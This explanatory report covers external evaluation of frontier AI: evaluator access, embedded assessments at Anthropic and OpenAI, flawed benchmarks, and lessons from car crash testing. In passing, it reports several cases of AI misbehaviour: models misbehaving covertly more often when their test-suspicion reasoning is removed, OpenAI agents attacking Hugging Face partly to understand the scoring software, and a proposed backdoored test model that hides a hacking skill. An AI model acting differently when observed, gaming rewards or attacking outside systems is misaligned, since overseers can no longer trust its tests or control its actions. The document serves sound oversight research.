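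Evaluators also need more than ordinary access to measure how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Working with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a task. When they removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test in two of its own models, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

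Apollo Research wants evaluators to get at least the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations (the model's internal states as it works). If a developer has a way of making its model less aware of tests, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, Apollo proposes that outsiders get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

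Parity is the easiest of these requests to defend, because the developer has already built the tools and decided they were worth using. The o3 experiment also shows that deeper access can change a result by a factor of nearly two. Apollo's claim that training can't easily disguise a model's internal activity is less certain. Researchers are still working out what patterns in that activity mean, and some patterns may reflect only the style of test questions. Apollo would also benefit from the access it recommends, since it specialises in testing for deception.

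### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An outsider who sees enough of a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, such as the size of its internal layers. An evaluator who tests classifiers will learn how to get past them, and the evaluator's notes would help attackers if they leaked. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and logging what evaluators do.

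Evaluators have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict using sets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private, R_E what the evaluator needs to know, P_E what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_D what the developer needs to know. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

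P_D ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_D

An evaluator may need information that the developer wants to keep private, such as the model's internal activity or its training data. The developer also wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but this also lets the developer see the test.

Evaluators want to keep their test items and scoring methods private, partly so that the items stay out of training data. A developer that knows the scoring method can also raise the score without improving what the test is supposed to measure. Items about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves.

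Most outside testing runs through an API, a connection to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. For this reason, the makers of the ARC puzzles tested o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. It is sensible to treat any item that has run on a developer's computers as partly used up and to keep fresh ones in reserve.

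Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible solutions. A neutral intermediary could watch the test and tell each side only what it needs to know, but the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptography might one day guarantee that nobody is logging the questions, though the researchers knew of no work towards this in 2025. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that shield data even from the computer's owner, had been tried in a demonstration, but it handled only simple question sets and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

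Secrecy can also make a test worse. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Evaluators can get much of that help by discussing tools and settings with the developer while keeping the test items private. Developers can also give each model version an arbitrary identification number, so that evaluators can check whether the version they tested is the one on sale. The number reveals nothing about the model's design.

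### How to set up an embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedding evaluators with a developer can give the evaluators deeper access and the developer better security. The evaluators can work on company laptops in supervised rooms at the developer's offices, so the developer doesn't have to send credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weaker than its own.

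The same precautions worsen the evaluator's privacy problem, because a developer that manages the laptop and logs its use can see the test items and the notes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment's independence. Their paper sets out seven choices that the developer and the evaluator have to make.

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
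|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three as a minimum |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing, if not continuous | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | A schedule, with extra reviews after incidents or major changes |
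| Terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Charnock and colleagues propose focusing first on how developers use AI inside their own companies. Tests run only before a public release can miss a model that a company never intends to sell, even if that model writes code and runs experiments there every day. The researchers would later add other subjects, such as how well the company protects its models from theft.

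Evaluators need several sources of information because each one can expose gaps in the others. A policy document may state that software monitors every agent, an engineer may mention an exception, and a test on the live system can show how much the exception matters. Live tests can set off false alarms and disrupt real work, so evaluators and the AI developer have to plan them together.

A fixed-length assessment is easy to budget for, but it may end just as something important turns up. Scheduled visits give the developer time to tidy up before each one. Reviews after incidents depend on the developer reporting the incidents. If the developer chooses every date, it may invite evaluators only when it expects good results. Continuous access avoids most of these problems, but it ties up scarce evaluators, and long contact may make them too friendly with the people they assess.

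The terms should let evaluators ask for more access during the assessment and require the developer to give reasons for any refusal. In the terms, the developer should also commit not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed limits.

Publication terms are the hardest to agree on. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad. Evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. The paper also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings altogether. The clause might lead more companies to take part, but if a developer used it, readers might learn only that an assessment had taken place.

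### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. METR thought another weakness would have been very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's systems fit together. This is good evidence that outside evaluators can find problems by working inside a company that they would miss without that access.

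However, the pilot covered only one kind of safeguard at one company, and plans for a return visit were tentative. Charnock and colleagues also found no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

The second embedded assessment followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR sent two employees and a contractor, according to CNBC (2026). They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when early drafts of the report left questions unanswered.

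The team couldn't question the model or inspect the infrastructure data directly. It depended on records from OpenAI, so it had to ask how the company had compiled them and request a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information other than an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms.

The team had far too many records for people to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* puts the cost at about $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which the company provided free. That is more than four times the cost of 30 human baselines of 32 hours each at $100 an hour.

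The agents that did the analysis ran on a model from the same family as one in the attack, so they may have shared its blind spots. A developer that wants a credible investigation could also pay for a rival's model, or let the evaluators choose one. But OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its internal records to a competitor, and evaluators would then have to check more of the work by hand.

Despite these limits, the investigation concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring software worked. Charnock and colleagues connect this with earlier signs that o3 had become more interested in rewards as training went on. The finding gives developers and evaluators a specific tendency to look for in training, long before a model is in a position to attack anyone.

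### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to since

In September 2026, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

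Drawing on the AI Evaluator Forum's published minimum conditions for embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no payment that depends on the result. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work.

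METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to meeting the conditions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

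Negotiations had been difficult. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the agreement became public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

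OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which Apollo has described in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Anthropic's chief executive pledged ongoing access | Four months |
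| Access | Roughly that of the risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
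| Information from staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share it | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The detail about Anthropic's staff comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it.

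The biggest difference is how each company decides what evaluators may see. METR starts with the access an employee has, minus a list of exceptions. Apollo gets the access OpenAI thinks its four-month project needs. The second approach can work well for a question both sides understood at the outset, but it makes an unexpected discovery less likely. Mowshowitz's complaint that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge is therefore fair. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement presented the agreements as part of its White House commitments without mentioning the stronger pledge.

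### Three dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". But two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this description and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and that close work with safety organisations remained core to its work. The public accounts don't show what information the three had handled or which rules OpenAI thinks they broke, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

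The dismissals could affect embedded assessments whichever explanation is correct. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them what isn't written down, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may avoid conversations that seem risky or say only what they would be happy for their managers to hear. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating exactly what its staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Private interviews, which METR has asked for, would also help.

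### Whether embedding produces new methods

So far, embedding has mostly let evaluators inspect existing systems more closely. METR's March pilot tested safeguards that Anthropic had already built, and the Hugging Face investigation reconstructed past events. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This work is valuable, but it won't necessarily give evaluators working elsewhere a better test.

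But inside access can lead to new methods. In the summer of 2025, the American government's institute got early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system was built. Its team later found weaknesses in the released product by combining ordinary hacking with ways of misleading an AI agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the project a preliminary step into a new domain of testing. This is a single example, reported by OpenAI itself, but it shows how learning about a system can suggest a test nobody had thought of.

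The most promising new methods use checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A test of the finished model would have given only the last figure. With several checkpoints, an evaluator can see when a behaviour appeared and ask the developer what changed then. Behaviour that shows up halfway through training may also be hidden by the end, because the model has learned to word its reasoning more innocently.

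Checkpoints would help with timing as well. A test maker could try a half-finished test on a model still in training, weeks or months before release, and fix the test's mistakes. Apollo has suggested that evaluators could start by giving their tests to the developer to run on its own checkpoints. That would take few resources and wouldn't delay the release. But the developer would then have the test items, so evaluators should use items they can do without.

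Apollo's work at OpenAI may lead to another kind of method. Its team will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the second can be checked with something like a conventional test. If Apollo publishes its procedure in enough detail, other evaluators could examine the same claims at other companies.

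Reading internal documents could also take up time that evaluators need for inventing tests. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people given as much material as an employee sees will spend most of their capacity keeping up. Krell works for a vendor and has no inside knowledge of the project, but his point is hard to dispute. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, so the six at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its staff. An organisation that small should keep some of its test builders outside the AI company, where they can build tests based on what the embedded team learns.

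### Whether closeness costs independence

An embedded evaluator works for months alongside people who are helpful, knowledgeable and often worried about the same dangers, which makes it easier to soften criticism of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments, or having their colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings. With rotation, though, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and knowledge of those systems is the main advantage of embedding.

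Job offers are a related problem. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. If it also covered the developer's competitors, it would slow the movement of trade secrets. But a few developers employ many of the people who understand these models, so a long ban might deter good candidates from becoming evaluators.

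Control over the published text is easier to deal with. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final version. Anthropic's newer terms are better because METR can publish over the company's objections and tell readers when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is closer to consulting, since Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

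Both companies also choose who assesses them and can decide not to renew, which puts more pressure on a team with a short contract than on one with a permanent place. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will end in about March 2027, so Apollo may be finishing its reports just as OpenAI decides whether to invite it back.

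## Checking the tests and the testers

A faulty test can give an evaluator the wrong result even with early access, the newest model and plenty of headroom. New tests are riskier than old ones because their faults are harder to notice. When a test is familiar, a strong model eventually gives a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong, and somebody investigates. But if no model can solve the test yet, everyone expects failures, so a broken problem looks like a hard one. Haste adds to the risk, because an evaluator trying to finish before the next release may skip weeks of careful review.

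### When a score measures the wrong thing

A test is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is supposed to show whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a real repair to a public program. The model gets the program's code and a description of the fault, and hidden checks test whether its repair works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem taken from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The original repair included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden checks load that function by name, but the problem description never mentions the name. The score on this problem may therefore depend more on memory than on skill, since a model that had seen the original repair in training might remember the name and pass, while another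 could repair the fault perfectly and still fail because it chose a different name.

An evaluator could run that problem flawlessly and still learn little from it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the evaluator can apply a method properly and that the method can support the claim.

### Three audits of well-known tests

| Test | Who found the faults | How | Result | When |
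|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which runs the test | AI-assisted review, then human review | Errors in 42% of 350 problems | 15 months after Epoch AI finished the main set, 11 months after Tier 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had released the test | Engineers examined 138 problems that a model often failed | Flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 | 18 months after release |
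| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, as a user of the test | Audit of the 731 public tasks | About 30% broken | Later in 2026, after OpenAI had recommended the test in February |

These percentages aren't comparable. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Of these, 82 were flawed, which is 16.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably.

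Epoch AI finished the 300 main FrontierMath problems in February 2025 and the 50 Tier 4 problems that June, according to systems-analysis.ru. It found the first errors individually. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, while scoring GPT-5.2, Epoch AI found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems and had to give several versions of the model credit they had earned. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. A month later, it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, as listed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

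Faults like these make models seem to have more room to improve on a test than they do. If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score about 67%. A model that scores 60% will seem to have 40 points left to gain when it has about seven.

Before SWE-bench Verified was released, three experts examined each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI reviewed the benchmark again when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. In 49 problems, the hidden checks were too strict, as with pylint. In 26, the checks tested for work that the description didn't mention. For instance, one description covered a single fault, but the checks covered three.

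With 82 flawed problems, a model that had never seen the answers could not count on scoring much above 83.6%. The leading model was already close to that, at 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the program. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Because strict checks had lowered scores and leaked answers had raised them, nobody could tell what the models would have scored without these flaws.

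OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. But NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited the public tasks and judged roughly 30% of them broken, partly because the checks were again too strict. OpenAI competes on these tests, so its judgments need outside checking too, though it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that any programmer can examine.

A much smaller review could have revealed the errors earlier. A random sample of ten problems would include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time at FrontierMath's error rate (1 − 0.58¹⁰) and 97% of the time at SWE-bench Pro's. Spotting the fault is harder, since a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Even so, a few weeks of work by people who hadn't written the problems would have been a small burden compared with a year of doubtful scores.

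Epoch AI's newest test does not use an answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a mathematician chose the problems and that they are written in Lean, a formal language that lets software verify proofs. But if the Lean version of a problem differs slightly from the question Erdős asked, a model could produce a valid proof without solving his problem.

### Repeating a test and sharing the software

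In a replication, a second team runs the same test on the same model. This can catch a wrong setting, a lucky run or a misreported score. It would not have caught the faults above, because both teams would have used the same wrong answer key.

Replication is also hard to do well. Brundage and colleagues note that many evaluations depend on unpublished prompts, particular experts or undocumented settings. Companies sometimes update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version when demand is high, without telling anyone. If a second team gets a different score, it may have found an error or tested a different model. A tool called stampr-AI helps by checking whether the "fingerprint" of a company's model has changed. For an unreleased model, the developer also has to give the second team access.

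Shared software removes some of the differences in how teams run tests. Two evaluators who both use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, can more easily trace a disagreement to the model or its settings. A large group of users is more likely to notice a bug, but any bug they miss will distort all their results. Evaluators also can't use Inspect to tell whether the tasks are valid.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls Inspect and HELM, another open-source framework, a real start, but finds that evaluators still lack common formats for reporting results. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that numbers are hard to compare when each firm invents its own test. Using the same tasks everywhere would solve that, but it would also give every evaluator the same blind spots. It seems better for evaluators to share software and a reporting format while each keeps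 some tasks of its own.

### Joint exercises by government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The exercises showed that automated scorers can disagree with human reviewers in some languages, a fault that an institute working only in English would probably have missed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of the second exercise's ten languages, the two disagreed in more than 5% of cases, including 18.9% in Japanese. In the third exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

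Joint exercises do less to keep tests current. The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, and the language tests in the second exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Anyone can download these three models, so the institutes could share them easily, but testing them reveals little about unreleased systems. Adan and colleagues found no further published exercise by October 2026, 15 months after the last one.

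Adan and colleagues also coded what each of the ten member institutes did in each of the three exercises. This gave 29 records, because the United States didn't take part in the third. From the published reports, they recorded whether an institute led the work, designed new parts of it, or only translated, annotated and analysed, and whether it ran the models itself or worked on another institute's results. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three exercises, and every other institute has one in two. The table shows in how many exercises each institute did each kind of work.

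| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which institutes ran models. The reports may also give more space to the leaders' work than to everyone else's, and the pilot report names only the three leaders.

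The division of work limits how much a joint exercise can check. An institute that receives finished results can find a mistranslation or a bad score, but it can't rerun a doubtful test. In the third exercise, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran their own tests, so they could check more of the process. Kenya, whose staff could best judge the Kiswahili results, had no control over the scoring software, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no member institute. Adan and colleagues can't show that this arrangement caused the scoring errors, but they sensibly propose giving every participant direct access to the models and having each one lead some part of the work.

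### Reviewing a method that outsiders can't repeat

Some tests are too large for an outside evaluator to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI gave it extra training to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company then asked outside assessors to review this work, because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skills to repeat it.

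OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review that lasted several weeks. OpenAI shared records of its test runs and details of the training with the assessors, who recommended improvements. The company changed its final procedure in response. It also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can judge the rejections.

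A review like this can catch a weak argument, a missing attack or a poor choice of test. It can also influence an experiment while there is still time to change it, which a replication can't. But reviewers depend on the evidence the developer shows them, so they could miss a bug in code they never run or an experiment nobody mentions. OpenAI's contracts at the time also required assessors to get its written approval before publishing.

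Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors have to rely more on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach even the lowest level.

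### Testing evaluators on cases with known answers

None of these checks directly measures how good an evaluator is. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests for this, in which an examiner analyses a sample whose correct result the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators. Where possible, the organisers would slip the test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators couldn't make a special effort on them.

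For example, an organiser might train a model to hide a hacking skill unless the user types a certain phrase, and see whether the evaluator can bring the skill out. This would expose poor elicitation and careless reading of transcripts. The test would need a fair number of cases, because an evaluator who misses 30% of hidden abilities will still find all of them 17% of the time in a five-case test (0.7⁵), but almost never in a 20-case test.

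Proficiency tests can't reveal a danger that the organisers haven't thought of. They also go out of date, since an evaluator who found a skill hidden in last year's model might not find one hidden in this year's. Nobody yet runs or accredits such tests for AI evaluators.

### The Forum's standard and nine gaps in current practice

The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 covers:

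- **Independence.** The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Nobody works on an evaluation of a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares directly.
- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put any question to the model, and ideally can study its internal workings. It also has enough time and computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
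- **Transparency.** The evaluator is open about its methods.

An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still use a test with a faulty answer key. The conditions also apply to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have enough access for a single good study but no assurance of access to the next model.

Brundage and colleagues compare outside assessment as it stood in January 2026 with the full auditing they want.

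| Aspect | January 2026 | Full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports with justified redactions |
| Access | Mostly what the public gets | Close to what trusted engineers inside the company get |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Early proposals and one-off contracts | Clear professional norms |
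| Continuous monitoring | Snapshots with an unknown shelf life | Constant checks, with findings downgraded as systems change |
| Scope | Mainly what models can do | The whole company, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers, by choice | Every frontier developer |
| Independence | Reliant on the company's goodwill | Access and income secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialist groups and government agencies | Many public and private evaluators that develop good practice together |

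Access has improved most since then, at least for the few evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Participation is still voluntary, so scale and independence have changed less. Brundage and colleagues suspect that a lack of time and resources is the biggest obstacle to rigour. Several of them work for evaluators that would gain business from full auditing, but the gaps they list match the short access windows and thin reports others have described.

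None of the nine aspects directly measures whether an evaluator's tests are up to date. Continuous monitoring comes closest, but it addresses changes to a model after a test. A test can also become outdated while the model stays the same, for instance when researchers discover a kind of misbehaviour the test wasn't designed to detect.

### How an overseer might notice an outdated evaluator

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues asked, as a question for further research, how a body that oversees evaluators could tell that one of them is falling behind. They suggest that evaluators renew their professional certificates periodically, and they mention a privacy qualification that people renew every two years. The leading developers each release a new model about every two months on average, so on that schedule a developer would release about 12 models between renewals.

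Kalkar and colleagues also want the overseer to inspect a selection of completed evaluations, some chosen at random, some because the stakes are high and some because of complaints. This should catch unsupported conclusions and missing records. But an outdated evaluator might still have followed an approved method, documented every step and drawn the right conclusion from its results. An inspector who reads only its files won't learn that the newest models can do things the test doesn't measure. They would also bar the overseer from running evaluations, to avoid conflicts of interest, so its staff might lack recent experience of testing.

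The checklist below illustrates what an overseer could ask for. No overseer uses it, and the warning signs are starting points that would need a trial.

| Item | What the evaluator reports | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom on each test | The best current model's result and the test's ceiling | The test will probably run out before a successor is ready |
| Newest model tested | The model's release date and the tests it took | Two or more major releases have come out since |
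| Days from access to report | The dates of first access, the report and the developer's decision | The report came after the decision |
| Tests retired in the past year | The reason for each retirement and the replacement | None retired, although one or more have no headroom |

METR would have had a mixed result on the checklist in early summer 2026. Its older suite had no reliable headroom left, but METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. An overseer would have learned nothing new from the checklist, because METR had already announced the suite's limit. The checklist would be more useful with an evaluator that had not disclosed such a limit.

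Such an evaluator could also game every item on the checklist. Short checklists encourage box-ticking, and Brundage and colleagues note that American inspectors of financial auditors have repeatedly complained about it.

Headroom is the easiest to fake, because anything that lowers the model's score increases headroom. An evaluator can use a weak harness, set a small computing budget or leave broken problems in the test. SWE-bench Verified appeared to have 19.1 points of headroom when the best model scored 80.9%, but flawed problems may have accounted for most of that. The overseer should ask for the result at the highest practical budget, and for evidence that every task has a correct solution and fair scoring. Real headroom can also disappear quickly, as it did on Zero Energy.

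An evaluator can appear up to date by running one quick test on each new model and its more thorough tests only on older ones. Listing the newest model that each test has been run on would expose this.

The number of days can mislead even when nobody cheats, because the developer controls the access window. Apollo Research's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra would look better on this measure than SecureBio's 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, though Apollo considered its result inconclusive. An evaluator under pressure to report faster may also drop the review that catches faulty tasks. The overseer should treat a late report as a problem but not reward a very early one.

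Counting retired tests rewards an evaluator for dropping several trivial ones or giving an old test a new version number, and penalises an evaluator for keeping a good test that lasts. The overseer could ask for the same models' scores on the old and new tests, which would show whether the new one is harder.

The overseer can make gaming harder by gathering some evidence itself. It could commission a second evaluator to test the same model, then investigate if either evaluator finds an ability that the other missed. This would reveal weak elicitation even if the first evaluator had filled in the checklist well, but it wouldn't reveal an outdated idea of the danger that both evaluators shared.

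The checklist covers only the tests an evaluator already has. Before the attack on Hugging Face, it would not have flagged that tasks in which several agents work together were missing. After each serious incident, an overseer could ask which evaluators had tested for that kind of behaviour and what they had found. This evidence comes only after the harm, but evaluators can't choose which incidents they are judged on.

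## How crash and emissions testers kept up with car makers

Car testers have decades of experience with manufacturers that adapt to their tests. An American and a European organisation rate how well new cars protect people. Neither can stop a car from being sold, but both have repeatedly replaced their tests as cars improved. The regulators who tested diesel exhaust had legal power, but for years they relied on a laboratory test that a car's software could detect.

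### The crash test of 2012

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit that crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first crash test, in 1995, 40% of the width of a car's front hit a barrier at 40 mph. IIHS rated about half of the cars marginal or poor at first. IIHS's *Who we are* says nearly every car has earned a good rating on that test since the 2013 model year.

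IIHS learned what the test was missing by studying real accidents. Among cars with good ratings, nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats were small-overlap crashes, in which only a corner of the car hits something, such as a tree. A car's crush zones, which crumple to absorb energy, lie mainly in the middle half of the front. A blow to the corner misses them and can drive the front wheel back into the driver's footwell.

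The new test therefore ran cars into a rigid barrier that overlapped only 25% of their width, on the driver's side. IIHS published the first results on 14 August 2012, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that two were rated good (the Acura TL and the Volvo S60), one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The poor ones included a Mercedes-Benz C-Class and an Audi A4.

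Volvo Cars' *New crash test aims to drive improvements in frontal collisions* (2012) says that the company had run similar crashes since the late 1980s. Volvo therefore had the better test more than 20 years before IIHS did. IIHS's contribution was to run such a test on every manufacturer's cars and publish the results.

### Stronger on the side that was tested

By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. To find out whether the changes also protected the passenger, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger side.

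Only one of the seven models, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. Engineers could not reliably find the problem by looking. Two models were visibly different on the two sides, but two others that looked symmetrical also did much worse on the passenger side.

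IIHS had encouraged car makers to start with the driver's side if that meant fixing more cars sooner, so those that did weren't cheating. Their changes made the driver's side safer, but a buyer might have wrongly supposed that a good rating covered the passenger side too.

IIHS also spot-checked the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, with the older 40% test, and both did well, which makes the cause clearer. Countries that drive on the left run a similar test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides, whereas no other organisation ran the small-overlap test. Several testers with slightly different procedures can therefore prevent a narrow fix that a single tester would reward, which is a good argument for having more than one AI evaluator examine the same danger.

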